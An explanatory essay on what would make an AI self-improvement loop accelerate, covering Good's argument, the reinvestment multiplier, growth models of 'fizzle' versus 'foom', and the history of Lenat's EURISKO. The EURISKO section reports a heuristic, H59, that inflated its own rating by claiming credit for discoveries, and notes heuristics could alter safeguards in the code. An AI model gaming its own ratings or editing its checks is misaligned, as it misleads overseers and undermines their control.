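# What would make an AI's self-improvement loop exponential

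## What it means for self-improvement to be exponential

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help to build their successors by writing and debugging code, proposing experiments and analysing the results, and the resulting systems are better at this work. In a self-improvement loop, an AI system helps to produce a better one, which then helps to produce the next. Since the 1960s people have argued about whether such a loop would speed up progress for a while and then fade, keep progress going at a steady percentage rate, or push that rate higher every year. The outcome depends on quantities that researchers can only partly measure, and people often describe it in imprecise terms.

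### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, a "baby Newton". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and guessed that it would come in 1978.

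He made the argument more precise three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and he concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

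"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises give us a machine that can design a better machine, but they don't establish how much better, or whether the next step will be as large. Suppose the first machine designs one 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but the series never gets more than about 21% better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (Tom Cunningham sets it beside Good's argument in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). This is an empirical claim, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways it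 could fail. Ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may run short of something it needs.

### What goes into a better model

The loop needs researchers, computing power (compute) and data. Researchers still choose the problems and judge the results. AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into producing a model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, usually on smaller models or partial runs. Inference compute runs finished models, including the ones that now help with research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the final training run, the best-known use of compute, took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and that experiments took the rest. The data ranges from the text that models first learn from to the specialised material that companies produce for later stages of training.

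The remaining ingredient is algorithms, the methods for turning compute and data into a capable model. Their improvement is usually measured as efficiency progress, the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. By one simple measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

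The loop closes when a more capable model helps find the next algorithm, which makes the next model more capable still. In a second, slower loop, better models earn more revenue, which buys the chips and data used to build better models. The two loops can have quite different strengths, so it matters which one an author means. A software intelligence explosion, for instance, is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed.

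### Four kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount each year, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage each year, so that each doubling takes equally long. Exponential growth can therefore be slow, although people often use the word to mean "very fast". Growth is super-exponential if the percentage keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Singular growth is the extreme case of super-exponential growth, in which thequantity would reach infinity at a finite date.

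| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Super-exponential: doubles, then triples, then quadruples … | Singular: 5 divided by the years left until year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | infinite |

The singular quantity in the last column only catches up with the linear one after four years, but a year later it has passed every finite number. Its first doubling takes two and a half years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The super-exponential quantity also grows fast, but it has a finite value in every year. So neither the height of a curve nor its recent speed is enough to tell which kind of growth produced it.

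Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, so their progress looks linear. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so "AI is improving exponentially" means little without a stated measure. Singular growth is still singular on a logarithmic scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm.

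### The reinvestment multiplier

Whether a self-improvement loop fades or sustains itself depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrated this in 2008 with an optimizing compiler. A compiler translates the code programmers write into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, it could be run on itself repeatedly.

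Normally this achieves almost nothing. The compiler comes out faster, but it makes the same translations as before, so a second pass finds nothing new to improve. Yudkowsky allowed one exception: a compiler with so many possible optimizations to search through that it always runs out of time. Make that compiler 20% faster and it gets through 20% more optimizing in the same time. Its next version is then 24% faster than the original, the one after that 24.8%, and the series stops at 25%. The first gain of 20% makes possible a further 4%, which makes possible a further 0.8%, and so on:

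1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

The number 0.2 is the reinvestment multiplier, k, which measures how much further improvement one unit of self-improvement makes possible. For any k below 1, the series has a finite total, 1/(1 − k). A k of 0.5 would double the compiler's speed and a k of 0.9 would multiply it by ten, but in both cases improvement would then stop. According to Yudkowsky, k was also below 1 for EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules.

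At k = 1 the sum has no limit, because each round adds as much as the last. Above 1 each round adds more than the last, and with k = 1.1 the gain fifty rounds later is more than a hundred times the first. The kind of growth depends on the unit. If a unit is a fixed amount of speed, k = 1 gives linear growth from round to round. If a unit is a doubling, k = 1 means that every doubling makes one more possible. That is exponential growth as long as the rounds take equal time, and anything above 1 is super-exponential. Models of AI progress mostly count in doublings or percentages, so 1 is the important threshold in them. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a modern version of k by dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1 and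 dies away if it is below 1.

Yudkowsky took the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. His 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* retells the start-up of the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, in Chicago in December 1942. Enrico Fermi had his team withdraw a control rod in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, until the last withdrawal, when it kept doubling every two minutes. The pile had reached a k of 1.0006, whereas at 0.9994 the radiation would have levelled off again.

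At a k of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. The pile doubled in two minutes because each round lasted around a tenth of a second. With the same k and one round a year, a loop would need more than eleven centuries. A loop with k above 1 will grow, but its speed also depends on the size of k and the length of each round. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact for another reason. Every fission repeats the last one, while nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. An AI system's k could only be an average over many different discoveries, and that average could change over time.

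Below k = 1, the neutron count levelled off, but the pile still multiplied the neutrons from its own background radioactivity. A research programme with people in it works in much the same way. If k is 0.5 and human researchers contribute one doubling, the loop adds a second. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it still depends entirely on the researchers' work.

### Exponential progress, exponential inputs

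AI progress is already roughly exponential on several measures. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR records how long professionals take on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate against those times. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the simplest curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

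The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on its own, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do anything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Ord points out that even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks in the test.

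This steady doubling doesn't by itself show a loop at work, because nearly everything that goes into AI has also been growing exponentially. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and revenue has roughly tripled annually. Estimates of efficiency progress range from about threefold a year for the first stage of training alone to tenfold for the whole process. With inputs growing like this, we would expect roughly exponential progress even if AI contributed nothing to its own development. In Burtsev's simplest formal model, extra money, compute or researchers likewise speed up progress without moving the system across the threshold.

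Isolating the loop means holding the other inputs fixed, with no more people, chips or data coming in from outside. One question is whether the loop could then keep growth exponential. In the simplest models this is a borderline case, in which AI gets better at finding ideas exactly as fast as ideas get harder to find. Another question is whether the loop could make growth accelerate, so that the percentage rate rises as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it is what most people who worry about an intelligence explosion have in mind.

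Growth in a model is singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. Something the model leaves out must take over before that date, though the model may still be a good guide for much of the way there. Progress could also be dangerous without such unusual growth. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the growth curve would keep its shape, but a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

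### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

Much of the public argument about these questions uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s, but people mean very different things by it. A note by two researchers at METR found that some writers, including Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that develops its successor with full autonomy. Cunningham quotes Clark separating a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity compounds. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each system in a long sequence to help produce a successor that can make further improvements with fewer resources. The two METR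 researchers gave up on the phrase as a technical term.

"Self-improvement loop" is the safer term because it covers everything from slight assistance to full autonomy and doesn't imply how strong the feedback is. More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean stronger feedback. A company might hand all of its research to AI and find that each round of improvement yields less than the one before, while another might have a k above 1 even though people still check and combine what the AI produces.

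## How EURISKO improved its own rules and why it stopped

EURISKO is the best-known early attempt at a self-improvement loop. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and worked on it into the early 1980s. The program looked for new ideas in several fields by following rules of thumb, and some of those rules produced new rules or changed old ones. It won a national wargaming championship twice and found new circuit designs. But the improvements to its rules never built up into lasting growth, and people still disagree about why.

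### AM, the program that ran dry

EURISKO grew out of AM (short for Automated Mathematician), which Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look next. With no theorem to prove, it altered and combined concepts, collected examples of the results, and spent more time on those its heuristics rated as interesting.

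One of AM's heuristics was to take an interesting function and study the inputs that give an extreme result. AM applied this to the function that lists a number's divisors. Some numbers have an extremely short list, with only two divisors, and these are the primes. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

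After about 200 discoveries, good ideas became rare, and AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets no longer suited the number theory that AM had reached. When he added some new heuristics to test this, the share of good concepts rose slightly.

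A person can't keep supplying new heuristics for every field a program wanders into. Lenat therefore wanted a program that would discover its own.

### Rules that work on rules

EURISKO stored everything as frames, which are named records with labelled slots. The frame for a weapon had slots for its class, its chance of hitting at various ranges, and its Worth, a rating from 0 to 1000. Heuristics were frames too, with slots for the conditions under which they applied, the actions they triggered and, like everything else, their Worth. A heuristic for generalising concepts could therefore work on a weapon, a mathematical function or another heuristic. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, calls treating them all alike the most important decision in the program's design.

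Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program as three nested loops. The outer loop picked a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days. Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. The middle loop took the top task, checked whether the reasons still held, and moved the task down the list if they didn't. The inner loop gathered heuristics that might help and ran them until they finished or time ran out. EURISKO then recorded which heuristics had succeeded and what resources they had used. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

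The energy gun, a weapon in the wargame Traveller, shows how a rating changed. Lenat entered it in June 1981 with a Worth of 500. EURISKO designed fleets and simulated battles between them, and after many tens of battles it found that enough armour made a ship invulnerable to energy guns. From then on, almost all the ships had that much armour. Ships with energy guns kept losing, and the gun's Worth gradually fell to 100. A separate rating, for how useful the concept was in EURISKO's own research, fell from 500 to 400 because comparing energy guns with other weapons had produced nothing useful.

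EURISKO arrived at its most famous rule by simulating fleet battles. It had the same heuristic that led AM to the primes, "investigate extreme cases", and this steered it early on towards ships and fleets with extreme features. After each battle it compared the two fleets and framed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these against its records of past battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others, and simulated those battles as well. This process produced the rule that the right fleet design is nearly always close to an extreme but not quite there. The final ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and the fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. Lenat presents the "nearly extreme" rule as a lesson from the battles and doesn't describe it as a rewrite of the older heuristic, though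 the change is usually told as a single edit to "investigate cases close to extremes".

One heuristic did rewrite itself. It made variants of a concept by copying the contents of a more interesting slot into a less interesting one. When EURISKO applied this heuristic to itself, it produced a near-copy that would run only if there was plenty of computing time. The added condition was useful because the original tended to set off long, explosive computations. The copy's Worth rose, the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually archived the original. This is self-improvement in the strict sense, but it only made one rule less wasteful, and Lenat doesn't report how much time it saved.

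### Fleets and circuits

Traveller players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 parameters, so nobody can try every design. Lenat, who had never played, typed in 146 concepts from the game and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to those most other entrants would bring. EURISKO then ran for 1,300 hours and, by Johnson's account, simulated about 10,000 battles.

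EURISKO settled on a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the fleet lost about 50 of its 96 ships and destroyed all 20 of the enemy's. EURISKO discovered another useful ship by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side of a simulated battle because it was too small and agile to hit. EURISKO made a rule of including one such ship, then found an unusual design that could destroy an enemy's lifeboat. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, the unhittable ship could stay in the battle alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and that he could repeat this indefinitely. His opponent surrendered without fighting.

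These were loopholes in the game, as Lenat admitted, and had little to do with real navies. Under the rules, for example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again. Many of its old designs were now illegal or useless, but its more general heuristics still worked. The "nearly extreme" rule quickly led to a ship with almost no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, and that a week would not have been enough the year before. This is the best evidence that EURISKO's improvements built on one another, because heuristics from the first search shortened the second. But Lenat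 gives no running time for the 1982 search, so the size of the gain is unknown. He also does not report whether those heuristics helped find better heuristics, which a self-improvement loop would need. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, and he withdrew.

Lenat also applied EURISKO to three-dimensional computer chips, with help from James Gibbons, a Stanford professor. The program generated an arrangement of materials, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, and checked whether it did something useful with less space, less power or fewer parts. Heuristics about symmetry soon led to a small device that computes two logical functions at once, which became the building block of the team's designs. Another discovery came from a bug. EURISKO had dropped the part of a definition that checked for the edges of a grid, so cells on the far right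 counted as neighbours of cells on the far left. This led to a very small memory cell that would work only on a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist.

About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the chip work took roughly ten times as much computing as the fleet work. Lenat thought EURISKO had done best with fleets and chips because people had barely explored either field and a computer could simulate both. He called this argument "admittedly circular", since he had drawn his criteria for a good field from the successes they were supposed to explain.

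### Lenat's part in the loop

EURISKO usually ran overnight. Each morning Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for winning the tournament and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of its time.

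Every morning's pruning added judgement from outside the program, and nobody ran EURISKO without it for comparison. So even if the heuristics had improved steadily for years, we couldn't determine the reinvestment multiplier k of the program alone from the record.

EURISKO's own ratings were also unreliable. A new heuristic called H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had full access to the program's code and could have changed any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat eventually protected a small layer of code from them. Another new heuristic proposed deleting every heuristic that EURISKO had created. Luckily, it was one of the first deleted. Because ratings steered the search, errors in them could compound just as improvements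 could.

### No curve to call flat

Nobody has published a measured improvement curve for EURISKO. The common description of its progress as "flat" or levelled off comes from Lenat and his readers. Lenat's 1983 paper explains why AM stopped but doesn't report a general halt for EURISKO. It describes EURISKO as a success and ends with plans to concentrate on chips.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from EURISKO's work in mathematics, which began with about 200 concepts. In about 500 hours, it considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, including eleven valuable new heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot. Lenat doesn't give a second count after another 500 hours or say how many of the later heuristics depended on the first eleven, and we would need both to tell whether the loop was fading.

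Lenat does mention signs of exhaustion in particular areas. In one run, EURISKO gave Traveller its own agenda and gradually ran out of things to try. Days later it merged what was left into the general agenda for games. In set theory and number theory, it found no powerful new heuristics specific to those fields. Lenat thought that people might already have exhausted them, or that his representation of the mathematics was too rigid.

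### Small edits and long programs

Lenat's own diagnosis concerned how the programs represented ideas. He and John Seely Brown discuss it in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), and the 1983 paper gives the details. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, and made discoveries through small edits to these programs.

One program that AM edited tests whether two sets are equal. It picks an element of one set, checks that the other set contains it, removes it from both, and repeats. AM dropped the check, so the program just removes some element from each set. The edited program tests whether two sets are the same size, which is a step towards the idea of number. Edits like this often produced useful mathematics because many useful mathematical ideas take only a few lines of Lisp, and a small change to the code can turn one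 into another.

Edits to heuristics almost never worked. In one case EURISKO took a heuristic that had often succeeded and changed an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version passed the preliminary relevance test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and made several new heuristics against such edits. A heuristic's conditions or actions could fill more than a page of Lisp, and most small changes to a page of code either do nothing or break it.

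So Lenat changed the language, replacing the two large slots for conditions and actions with dozens of smaller ones, each for a particular kind of test or action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small edits again produced a high percentage of useful heuristics. As a program's ideas grow more complicated, though, their descriptions get longer and small edits produce fewer useful heuristics, so the language has to keep growing. EURISKO added about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat did much of the redesign himself, over six years.

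Good evidence supports this explanation, because changing the language changed the results. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison without figures for how often edits succeeded, and much else in the program changed over those years.

### What Cyrano added

Ken Haase, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built his own version of EURISKO, called Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) argued that a good fit between language and subject was not enough, and that each round of discovery must also leave its results in a form the next round can work on.

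In a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) showed how AM had failed to do this. AM reached the concept of number through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which looked for a standard way to represent things that were alike in some respect. Given lists of the same length, it replaced every element with the letter T, so that a list of five Ts could stand for the number five. But CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple ways of altering lists, and a list of Ts had no structure left for it to work on, so the heuristic behind AM's most important advance could be useful only once.

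In Cyrano, the corresponding heuristic defined the whole class of five-element lists as a new concept, which other heuristics could then be applied to. Haase expected this version to lead to ideas such as modular arithmetic. By 1987, Cyrano had not got far enough for him to learn how to choose among the many abstractions it could form. This choice matters because keeping the cycle going supplies more candidates without making the good ones easier to find, and the possibilities multiply quickly. A hundred concepts combined in pairs give ten thousand candidates, and those combined in pairs give a hundred million.

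A commenter on *lets reimplement eurisko*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Yudkowsky disputes Haase's claim to have improved on EURISKO. Whether or not Haase did, Cyrano explains one way a loop can break and gives no example of one that keeps growing.

### Missing knowledge or weak search

Lenat later blamed the halt on missing knowledge. In the 1980s he started Cyc, an enormous hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. According to the Alignment Forum, its original purpose was to supply EURISKO with general knowledge. His earlier papers contain hints of this view. For example, when EURISKO tried to model its users from clues such as how they typed, it learned very little. Lenat wasn't surprised, because the program had no deep model of how people use computers.

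In Traveller, however, experienced players designed fleets by analogy with real warfare, and Lenat thought that EURISKO's lack of common sense helped it avoid their assumptions. Broad knowledge may matter less where a program can test every idea in a complete simulation. If people have to enter the knowledge by hand, it sustains a self-improvement loop only once it helps the program acquire more by itself.

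Yudkowsky blames EURISKO's stall on weak optimisation and a lack of insight. The program's changes to itself were either blind mutations or the products of simple rules. By "insight" he means knowledge that makes a wide range of other problems easier to solve, and EURISKO had too little of it for one improvement to lead to many more. Several of its failures fit this account. Lenat had wanted EURISKO to improve its own control code, which determines what it does next, but every attempt produced bugs. He attributed this partly to its "inadequate mastery of programming". When EURISKO edited other parts of its code, it often replaced a general test of equality with a faster, narrower one. A few of these replacements helped, but most introduced errors.

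One could say of any program that stops improving that its search was too weak. To test whether this explains why EURISKO stopped, we would need to know in advance how strong a search must be to sustain improvement, and EURISKO's record provides no such threshold.

Computing power was scarce as well. AM's machine had 256k of core memory, and Lisp took up 140k of it, according to the specifications white-flame reproduces in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. When AM's hit rate fell from 62.5% to under 10%, AM needed more than six times as many attempts to produce each good concept. A faster computer could have made up for one such fall, but if the hit rate kept falling, the program would have needed ever more computing power to keep producing good concepts at the same rate.

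### Was there much self-improvement to explain?

In the 1980s, G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued that Lenat's description of AM didn't match the program closely enough for readers to tell what had produced its discoveries. Haase, who called their criticisms "careful and well-thought-out", gave an example that supports them. AM produced lists of Ts, and Lenat himself named them "Numbers" and connected them with what people mean by a number. Still, Haase wondered whether the dispute partly reflected the different outlooks of theorists and experimentalists.

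Ritchie and Hanna were writing about AM, but later commentators have raised similar doubts about EURISKO. Its changes to its own code were mostly small, and Lenat could easily have made them by hand. Its surprising discoveries came in a game whose rules he had typed in, so they may show that it was good at learning a game rather than at improving itself. The 1982 victory is a partial answer to these doubts, because it depended on heuristics that EURISKO had found itself and that still worked after the rules changed. However, EURISKO was still playing the same game with Lenat's help.

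Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out why it had succeeded and failed. Haase praised Lenat for following up a failure at all, which he considered new in AI research. Lenat did follow AM with another program, but it differed from AM in many ways at once. To find the cause of the halt, he would have had to change one thing at a time.

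Someone could now do this. Lenat later said that he had kept no copy of either program, but in November 2023, three months after his death, a programmer searched for file names from his thesis and found both in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame, who describes the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports that another user has run EURISKO "with almost no changes". That user's page, *EURISKO* by seveno4, explains how to run it on Medley, a version of the Lisp system that Lenat used, but gives no results. An experimenter could leave the program running without pruning and count the useful heuristics it finds in each successive thousand hours. People would have to judge which heuristics were useful, since H59 showed that the program's own ratings could mislead.

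### What each explanation implies

On Lenat and Brown's account, a lasting loop needs a language in which a small change to a heuristic usually produces another that works. The language would also have to improve along with the heuristics. On Haase's account, every round must produce something the next round can build on. A single impressive step is then poor evidence of a loop, and a good test would follow the program through many rounds.

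If EURISKO stopped because it lacked knowledge, the same search methods should get much further in a program with more knowledge of the world. If Yudkowsky is right, extra knowledge will help only if it makes the program better at choosing which changes to try. Researchers can test both ideas with modern self-modifying programs, which start with far more general knowledge and can write working code. If the critics are right, explaining why EURISKO stopped would first require an experiment that measures how much of the improvement comes from the program and how much from the people who run it.

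## Models of the loop: returns to research and the time each round takes

Nobody measured EURISKO's progress from round to round, so we can't tell from its record whether each improvement made the next one easier or harder to find. Researchers who build mathematical models instead assume how quickly research gets harder and how much a better AI adds to it, then work out what kind of growth follows. Most recent models of the self-improvement loop are versions of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth.

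### Jones's equation

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and Ȧ is how much it rises per unit of time. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for effort lost as the number of researchers grows. Two teams may work on the same idea, and large groups spend more of their time coordinating. Doubling the speed of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5.

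The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

Each time technology doubles, the growth rate the same team produces falls by half if β is 1 and by about 29% if β is 0.5. For any β above zero, a fixed number of researchers can't keep growth exponential. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by arguing that better technology had also supported a larger population, and so more researchers.

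Technology grows at a steady rate only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. It then grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce, and this ratio is the returns to research, r. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 2% a year. Economists can therefore estimate r from research done by people, before AI takes any of it over.

### When AI supplies the labour

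Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a given amount of computing yields, and hold the stock of compute, C, fixed. The labour going into research is then L = CA. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, sets the problem up this way. Putting CA in place of L gives

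Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of

Ȧ/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. If β is larger than λ, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If λ is larger, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises, and in this model A reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI calls the falling case "fizzle" and the rising case "foom", names it takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

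The same formula shows how fast the loop fades or accelerates, because each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.83 and each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. With r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each takes about 19% longer. If the first doubling takes a year:

| Time taken, in months | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
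| Second | 14.3 | 12 | 10.7 |
| Fifth | 24 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Tenth | 57 | 12 | 4.2 |
| First ten together | 295 | 120 | 75 |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 110 |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about nine times the length of the first. But the acceleration is gentle at first, and someone watching the first two or three doublings could easily miss it.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the same point without the algebra in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In its toy model, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, the four AIs then running take four and a half months. The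 workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the number of papers instead rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the whole series, however many doublings follow, fits into eight months. The borderline case is when the number of papers exactly doubles each time, so that every doubling takes two months.

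r determines only whether the loop speeds up or slows down, and how quickly it does so depends on λ and β separately. Halving both leaves r at 1.2, but each doubling is then only about 6% shorter than the last, and all the doublings together take about eighteen times as long as the first.

### What "fading" means in this model

Counted in doublings, r does the job of the reinvestment multiplier k. Take r = 0.8 again. In the long run, each time the total time spent on research doubles, a fixed workforce would double efficiency 0.8 times. In the loop, those 0.8 doublings also increase the workforce, which yields a further 0.64 doublings, then 0.51, and so on:

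0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4

So the loop produces five times as many doublings as the fixed workforce would. The same sum gave the self-optimizing compiler its 25%, but this loop continues after the point where the compiler stopped, because the AIs keep working and their research keeps accumulating. Below r = 1, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero while efficiency keeps rising without limit. Ord notes that diminishing returns of this kind can never stop progress. A model needs another assumption to produce a plateau, such as a maximum possible efficiency.

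A fading loop can also be fast for a while. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give roughly a thirtyfold improvement in under a year. With r = 3, those last four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates above 1 on this scale too, but with λ = 1 all other values differ. A returns figure of 1.2 corresponds to about 1.17 in Ord's notation, 0.8 to 0.75, and 0.5, which gives linear growth, to 0.

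### More workers or better ones

Strictly, A counts only efficiency. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AIs of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since the AIs could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent. Forethought tries to include such gains by counting a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as a doubling of efficiency would. The equation then doesn't have to change, but it's hard to see how anyone would measure that equivalence.

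It also matters whether the extra efficiency goes into more researchers or faster ones. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson said that the simplest standard growth models use a single total for labour, covering both the number of workers and how fast each one thinks. Yudkowsky replied that a hundred times as many people achieve much less than the same people working for a hundred times as long. The distinction affects the threshold in Jones's equation, because duplicated effort comes from many people working at once. If AIs think twice as fast, and their experiments also run twice as fast, the whole research programme takes half the time, as if λ were 1. The loop would then accelerate for any β below 1, even if adding more AIs in parallel helped little. But it would be hard to double the speed of experiments, because they need compute and the model holds compute fixed.

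### Researchers who run on their own chips

An older family of models concerns speed alone. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered Moore's Law, the trend by which computing speed doubles about every two years. Suppose AIs supply all the labour behind the trend and run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

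2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years the AIs would be infinitely fast. In terms of Jones's equation, Solomonoff's model has λ = 1 and β = 0, because every doubling needs the same amount of work as the last. But as Ord points out, Moore's Law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going.

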